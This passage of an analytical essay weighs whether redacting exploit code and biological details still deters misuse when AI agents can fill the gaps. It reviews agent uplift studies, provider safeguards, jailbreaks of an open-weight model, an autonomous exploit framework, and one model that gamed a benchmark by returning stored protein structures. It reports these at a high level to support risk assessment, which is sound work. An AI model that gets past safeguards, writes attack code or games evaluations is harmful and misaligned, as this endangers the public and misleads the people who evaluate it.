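The people in the RAND trial used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and carry it out. A coding agent can carry out the steps itself. In April 2026 RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

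An agent of this kind brings a model's own success rate and its uplift to novices closer together, but they are still different quantities. A rough way to relate them is

uplift = (s × r × a) − b,

where s is the chance that a person gets the agent running and gives it a workable goal, r is the chance that the model then agrees to help, a is the chance that the agent succeeds, and b is the chance that the person would have succeeded without AI. Laboratory tests mostly measure a. For example, take an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, and novices who would never succeed alone. If 60% of them can set it up and the model agrees half the time, the uplift is about 29 percentage points. With a model that never refuses, it is 57.

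Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without security expertise. They also think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Unskilled attackers, or "script kiddies", used to depend on code that better programmers had prepared. An agent can now write and run that code on request, which directly challenges the reason for withholding exploits from such attackers.

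But RAND did not repeat the trial with novices. The researchers knew each challenge had a solution, and they could tell when the agent was stuck. Their targets were passive systems with no defenders. A novice attacking a real company has none of these advantages, so the rerun is strong evidence about a but only suggestive evidence about s. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

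Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic claim that a lone operator needs no specialised expertise to turn a month's fixes into exploits, but no novice took part in their experiment either.

RAND's rerun makes the claim more believable than Anthropic's own experiment does, because RAND needed only plain instructions and an ordinary coding agent. But the Windows kernel is a much harder target than training exercises, and Opus 4.8, which is newer than either model RAND used, produced no exploit there that gave full control. The claim may turn out to be right, but it is a forecast about what people will do, and the evidence so far comes from tests of models.

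Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a more general version of this objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that a risk assessment must also cover whether attackers adopt the models and how much damage could follow. In their tests, models complied with most requests for help with realistic security tasks, but the answers were only moderately accurate. Beginners may not notice mistakes that an expert could correct. This is less of a problem when an agent can run its code and check whether it works.

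### Offenders with little skill

Some offenders also seem to have used AI to do what they could not do alone. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a person who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller depended on its Claude model to produce working malware. If that is right, AI had already helped at least one person make malware beyond their own skill at a time when chatbots gave the RAND volunteers little measurable help.

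Anthropic based this on how the seller used its service, and it could not observe what the seller would have done without it. Criminals can also copy or buy existing ransomware. The asking price is not evidence that buyers used the product successfully. No one can tell from such a case how many people tried the same thing and failed, or succeeded with a model whose developer wasn't monitoring its use.

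The seller's customers needed neither programming skill nor the ability to direct an AI model. In the terms used for dual-use releases, the seller had made a packaged tool. So even if only a few novices can get a working exploit out of an agent, withholding code may fail once they start selling the results. Criminals have long sold each other tools, and AI increases the number of people who could become suppliers.

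Anthropic could find this seller because the work passed through its systems, and it closed the account. A researcher who withholds an exploit has no comparable way to learn that somebody has rebuilt it.

### The provider's safeguards

When a researcher withholds code that an AI model could write, the company that runs the model decides whether the model supplies it. Deterring misuse then depends less on the researcher's redactions than on the company's rules and how well it enforces them.

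Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), monitor activity afterwards, and limit who can use the most capable versions. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more. The refusals slowed people down, which may be one reason the measured uplift was small.

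Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of its most capable public model, sorts security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
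| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in general, though many requests are blocked as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing updates, studying malware | Allow |

Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from public reports or fixes. It tries to withhold the same code that a cautious researcher left out. Its classifiers also have a safety margin, so they let a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers block more requests from honest users.

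With the current versions, access can depend on the user instead of the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. A security team that Anthropic has vetted could therefore ask Mythos to rebuild a missing exploit, while an anonymous customer who asks Fable for the same thing should get a refusal.

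In principle, this is better than having the author withhold the code. An author who leaves an exploit out of a paper keeps it from hospitals as well as criminals, but a provider that checks identities well can tell them apart. A provider can also withdraw a model after releasing it, whereas nobody can recall a published exploit. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was. About two weeks later the government allowed around 100 vetted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic has since restored Fable 5 worldwide.

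The arrangement also concentrates the risk, because all such safeguards sometimes fail, and a failure at one provider can let users recreate the code withheld from many publications.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures severity partly by how much an attacker gains over the tools already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have counted as a real gain for attackers, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, refusing to write an exploit prevents little harm once a freely available model will write it.

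### Models without a provider

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, loses most of these safeguards. It can't monitor copies on other people's machines, close a user's account or take the model back. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two tests of refusal. In the first, the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. In the second, it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench.

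The ExploitBench test is much closer to what withholding code is meant to prevent. Honest researchers also rebuild exploits from fixes, so a request to do this doesn't have to look criminal. GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked criminal.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is much better at this work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, giving selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before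 using their most capable models for exploit work.

Z.ai's own tests compare the model with its predecessor. Baptista and Chen, in a news report on the launch, also give the figures for Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, mainly triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits from fixes | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
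| ExploitGym, exploits within two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, exploits within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working exploits. Withholding a proof of concept that only causes a crash therefore does little to deter someone with GLM-5.3, but withholding a difficult working exploit may still deter them.

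CAISI's results make Z.ai's figures more credible. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's own 24.4%, and scored April's Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The test conditions probably differed somewhat, but GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview's level on this benchmark within about five months. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code.

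The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks on simulated networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the 13 scenarios, completed three at least once, and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company reviewed, so the model's score probably overstates how well it would do with unfamiliar software. This is less reassuring when the target is a popular open-source program, because an attacker benefits from memorized code as much as from the model's reasoning.

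In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious people can do, although defenders can use it too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards work, but Irregular's test, in which the model refused nothing, also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

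In the uplift formula, a model like this raises r almost to one but may not raise s as much. KIberblick puts the minimum memory needed to run GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most people would have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could in principle monitor its customers and close accounts, which would restore some of the control that Z.ai gave up. Users can avoid this monitoring by running their own copy, but that takes more money and some technical ability. Ament and colleagues' Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each in model fees, but working out how to run them cost far more.

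### How far open models trail

Safeguards on the best closed models can still delay misuse until an open-weight model catches up. Two organisations have estimated how long that takes.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks. The easiest were suited to technical people with little security knowledge, and the hardest to experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

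It was further behind in a longer test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether the model lacked security skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

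In the institute's tests of models from January to September 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months, so they appear to have been catching up. They were also cheaper. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, includes GLM-5.3. On an index that combines security tests, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. This does not necessarily mean that open models slowed down after July. Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests, and UK AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag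 of only four months for general AI capabilities in the first part of 2026, so closed models may keep a somewhat longer lead in security.

A lag of several months is long compared with many patch gaps. If only closed models can write a particular exploit, and their safeguards hold, Firefox users who wait 19 days for a fix should have it well before an open-weight model can write the exploit. For a device that never receives fixes, the lag only postpones exposure. It gives no protection where an open-weight model can already write the exploit, so a researcher deciding today whether to leave out an exploit that GLM-5.3 could write cannot count on another six months.

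Some commentators think that safeguards are therefore not worth much effort. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may not be far off, since Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less, though the estimate was for AI capabilities in general.

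The argument is persuasive about the long run but gives too little weight to what defenders can do in the meantime. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, so the value of those months of early access depends on how many of the flaws defenders repaired before GLM-5.3 appeared.

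## Redacted publication in biology

Coding agents are unusually well suited to filling in withheld exploit code, because the missing part is itself code and a computer can check it. Biologists also withhold gene sequences, lists of mutations and details of laboratory procedures, and have debated the practice publicly for well over a decade. AI assistants seem to have weakened the case for withholding biological software much more than the case for withholding laboratory methods, although the best evidence on laboratory work comes from models more than a year old.

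### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

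In December the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work, including the mutations the viruses had acquired, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Papers to Publish*. The board feared both bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Redaction could reduce the risk of accidents by keeping other laboratories from repeating the experiments, but not the risk from the viruses the two teams already had. In a joint comment quoted by The Scientist, more than 20 board members wrote that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits".

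Opponents answered that health officials needed the list of mutations to look for them in wild and farmed birds. Countries might stop supplying virus samples if scientists kept the results from them. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts, so the information was no longer fully secret. Some thought a capable laboratory could repeat much of the research from the outline alone.

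The proposed compromise was to publish shortened papers and give the rest to researchers and health officials who could show that they needed it. The US government began planning such a system but never got it working. Nobody could settle quickly who would hold the details, who would qualify, or how to stop a recipient from passing them on. US export controls generally exempt openly published research, so removing part of a paper could also make it harder to send that part to a colleague abroad. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he submitted his revised paper.

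In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts in Geneva, who recommended full publication, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog emptywheel (2012). At the end of March the US board, the NSABB, reviewed revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012). The NIH, the US agency that had funded both studies, reported that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that he thought a better understanding of the public-health benefits had influenced the board. *Nature* published his paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's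 in June.

Nobody tested whether a reader of the shortened papers could have supplied what was missing, so the dispute doesn't prove that redaction fails in biology. The board changed its mind mainly about the benefits and risks of publishing. The dispute is better evidence about vetted access, which failed because the people involved were trying to devise it in a few months, for papers that were already written and that laboratories in many countries wanted to use.

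### Botulinum and horsepox

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They withheld the gene sequence because no existing antitoxin appeared to work against the toxin. They intended to release the sequence once there was a treatment, much as security researchers withhold details of a software flaw until there is a fix.

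By 2015 the sequence was public, and government scientists had found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The threat that justified withholding the sequence was therefore smaller than it had first appeared. Other scientists needed the sequence to examine the claim that the toxin was new, so withholding it made it harder to find out whether the secrecy was necessary.

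In January 2018, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta published a paper in *PLOS ONE* on how it had built the horsepox virus from commercially made DNA, and withheld very little. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination eradicated from the wild by 1980. Critics argued that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, and that its stated benefit, a possible new vaccine, was too small to justify the risk. Evans replied that scientists had been building smaller viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002, so the result was predictable and governments needed to prepare for it.

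The journal's dual-use research committee concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. But by then the team had done the work, and a WHO committee had described it in a public report. The WHO committee judged that the project had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. Evans's laboratory had years of experience with this family of viruses, though, and specialists can easily underestimate how much of their work would be hard for others.

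### Access by tier

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) came with the kind of access system that the H5N1 papers lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The team tested whether this software would still recognise dangerous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. It missed some, and the team told the software's makers privately and published after several had improved their products. The improved programs flagged about 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unknown how many would work.

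The paper itself is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material by how much harm it could do:

| Level of hazard | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Summaries that carry little risk |
| Middle | Sensitive technical data |
| Highest | The software that could do most harm |

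Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This system resolves most of the questions that stopped the H5N1 plan, partly because its task is easier. The main users of the withheld material are people who build or study DNA screening, a fairly small group whose employers are easy to identify, whereas the H5N1 details were potentially useful to any laboratory that monitored bird flu. Alexanian also worked for IBBIS, so the organisation was involved before publication and did not have to take over a stranger's data afterwards. That made the arrangement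 practical, though an outside body would be more independent.

Tiered access controls who gets a copy of the code, but it can't stop someone from writing an equivalent program.

### Rebuilding withheld biological software

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) examined how well coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. Such tools propose new molecules or proteins, and some developers keep the code private for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. The researchers, from UK AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, chose three tools: an unnamed closed-source program for designing molecules, and two public programs for designing proteins, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3.

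Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the original paper, along with the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. The team then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure, where 100% means an equal score. Two of the four models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, were open-weight. Claude Fable 5 refused the tasks.

| Tool | Average scores with the abstract only | Average scores with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
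|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecule designer | 101–102% | 99–101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | 68–101% | 77–110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol | 0–20% | 0–23% | $31 |

The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest, with three attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on RFdiffusion3, but only because it returned known protein structures from a stored list instead of building the tool. The other models sometimes got a partial score with unnaturally simple structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not count any attempt as a clear success.

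For the two simpler tools, publishing only the abstract provided little protection. Access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score by about eight percentage points and made no useful difference for the closed-source tool. The best model, given only the abstract, scored higher than ProteinMPNN's own training code, which reached 89% when the team ran it under the same limits.

However, the results for the closed-source tool are less impressive than they look. The main measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. Nearly every competent program scores close to the maximum on this measure, and valid molecules aren't necessarily useful. A customer of the original tool might find the copy much worse, and the team does not claim to have reproduced the whole program. The agents may also have remembered published code. An AI judge found signs of this in 17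 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the closed-source tool.

The agents also received the training data. In biology, data can be much harder to replace than code, because an agent that can rewrite a missing program still can't supply missing measurements. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures behind it took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

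Righetti and colleagues warn that safeguards that depend on coding being difficult may not last long. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to undo a safeguard on a published biological model in a weekend, for about $760. Because the engineer already had AI expertise, this is weak evidence about complete beginners, but it suggests that someone with expertise in either AI or biology can now often manage without the other.

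### Novices at a computer

The agents that rebuilt these tools worked alone, whereas Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people using AI models. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with up to 13 hours to finish. Some participants had only the internet, and others could also use models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

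AI access raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison.

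Novices using the models often did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting everything the models could offer. An agent that carries out the work itself may remove that limitation. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.

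AI made no measurable difference on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. This exception is relevant to redaction because everyone had received the published paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped most.

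If the researchers are right, a published paper and an AI assistant can partly substitute for each other, so withholding the paper would do less to stop someone who has the assistant. The study can't confirm this because nobody attempted the problem without the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

### Laboratory skill

Hands-on lab work in biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three forms. The first is expert judgment that people could write down but usually don't. The second is physical skill, such as the steady handling that keeps a sample clean. The third is knowledge held by a team whose members each know part of the job.

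A missing laboratory step is harder to reconstruct than missing code because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A coding agent can test its work within seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days for an experiment to fail and then not know whether the instructions, the materials or her own technique caused the failure. An agent can make twenty attempts in an afternoon, but a biologist who needs a week for each would take almost five months. Each laboratory attempt also uses up materials that somebody has to supply.

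Jia and colleagues think that biosecurity specialists rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. Their argument, which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, is a useful correction to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. But the fact that many people learn a technique in a course or a job is not evidence that someone working secretly and alone would learn it as quickly.

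### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with bench work took place between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices an equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no written procedures. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

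The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

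Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

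So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. In a companion study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 12% of participants to finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. A co-author of the trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

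Nobody had redacted the standard techniques that the internet-only group needed, and 71 of its 76 members still failed to complete the core tasks. Removing a step from a paper would have made little difference to most of them, because they could not have carried out the full procedure either. Redaction matters more for trained biologists, who have the laboratory skill and may lack only the particular finding. They are the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", and the Active Site trial did not include them. METR's post calls for trials with experts but says they are likely to be considerably harder to run.

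Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of what they needed was a demonstration. But some participants failed because of bad plans as well as poor technique. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Participants had to choose materials and a method before any bench work, and they could do this entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested wrong materials, and that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked.

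Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than 21%. Some failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill were therefore due to bad planning, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had received a correct plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better advice could plausibly have raised success on this task a good deal without improving anyone's manual skill, though participants would still have had to complete the other core tasks themselves.

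The trial was also easier in some ways than acting alone. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into tasks, so participants did not have to equip a laboratory or carry out the whole project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and many were inexperienced at using AI. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's post proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million.

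Automation could eventually make some bench work a matter of software. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments from ordinary written requests and direct the equipment that carries them out. The person making the request may therefore need less laboratory skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, repaired some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and did not measure how much a novice could do with the laboratory.

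## What attacks since 2025 show

In laboratory tests, AI models can often supply the exploit code that researchers leave out. If attackers now do the same, attacks on known flaws should begin sooner after disclosure, whether or not anyone has published working code. Attackers exploited more known flaws in 2026, and investigators have found at least one operation designed to build exploits from fixes without human help. But investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker wrote an exploit with AI, wrote it by hand or copied it, and the usual figures on attack speed don't separate these cases.

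### Flaws attacked within days

React2Shell, a flaw in the widely used web software React, became public together with its fix on 3 December 2025. It let a stranger run commands on a vulnerable website's server. Lachlan Davidson, the researcher who found it, at first held back his exploit. Amazon reported attack attempts within hours, some from groups it linked to the Chinese state, and a working exploit was public the next day.

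Attackers did not wait for working code, but many tried public code that didn't work. Amazon described one attacker who spent almost an hour adjusting failed attempts. Because attempts like these did not necessarily lead to break-ins, the lack of a working exploit may still have held off less capable attackers for about a day. The repeated attempts could have come from a coding agent or a patient person, and Amazon did not attribute them to AI.

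A flaw in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing server, became public on 1 October 2026, and attacks began the next day. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AI-assisted research uncovered the flaw, but this doesn't show that the attackers used AI. The one-day gap is consistent with an attacker having a model write the exploit, but Errata Security said in 2008 that it wrote exploits that quickly by hand a couple of times a month.

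The same uncertainty applies to a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, found by an AI research agent and disclosed in February 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven days. The count doesn't show whether each group could write its own exploit or one exploit was passing between them.

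The evidence of AI use is better for the August attack on PaperCut, the print-management software that one operator's agents broke into four days after its flaws became public. But Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers had been using both flaws before disclosure, so someone had already developed exploits without relying on published material. Researchers also used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. The operator could have obtained the code from an earlier attacker or a researcher. According to GreyNoise, the agents wrote it themselves, but Riley says only that the campaign is believed to have relied on AI for its exploits.

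| Flaw | Became public | First reported attacks | AI use by the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| React2Shell | 3 December 2025 | Within hours | Not shown |
| BeyondTrust | February 2026 | Within four days | Not shown |
| PaperCut | Late August 2026 | Before disclosure | Believed, for a campaign four days after disclosure |
| Rejetto HFS | 1 October 2026 | The next day | Not shown |

In all four cases, withholding an exploit could have given defenders a few extra days at most. But these flaws made the news because attackers moved fast, so they are not typical.

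### An operation that built exploits from fixes

Google's report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, of 16 November 2026, contains more direct evidence that attackers are using the method that Anthropic and Epoch AI tested. Google's threat-intelligence group found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework used several language models, some running locally, and was meant to analyse new fixes for popular web applications, build exploits from them and launch the attacks without human involvement. Riley notes that Google had said in its previous quarterly report that it had not observed a fully autonomous system of this kind attacking real targets.

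Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the framework's code, but it did not name a group or a state. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education as the targets (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

The headline *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) goes a little further than the words quoted from Google, which say that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Markovic reports that a comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot". The server held data stolen from victims, so some attacks had succeeded. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, and some of the data may have come from those rather than from AI-written exploits. A success rate would be better evidence on whether withholding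 working code deters misuse than the system's existence is.

Even so, the finding matters because the framework started from the fix and did not need a published exploit. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on known flaws than to search for new ones, because a fix gives the model limited material to examine. OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel suggests this advantage may not last.

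Google's notice of the report, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes a defensive product built on the company's own AI. That commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words like "threshold", but not to doubt that the server existed.

### Telling whether an attacker used AI

Investigators can usually judge whether AI was involved only from the attack itself or a copy of the code. In May 2026 Google said it was highly confident that criminals planning a mass attack had used a model to find a flaw and write an exploit. According to The Next Web, the clues in the code were invented severity scores, explanatory comments like those in teaching material, and tidy textbook formatting. Google discovered the plan and worked with the software's maker on a fix before the criminals could attack.

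These are clues about style. An attacker who wants to hide AI use can delete the comments. A skilled programmer can write an exploit and then ask a model to tidy it, which leaves the same clues. The clues are good evidence that a model handled the code, but weaker evidence that it did the part that used to require an expert. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which disclosed the case, refers to the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, but that phrase covers many uses besides writing exploits.

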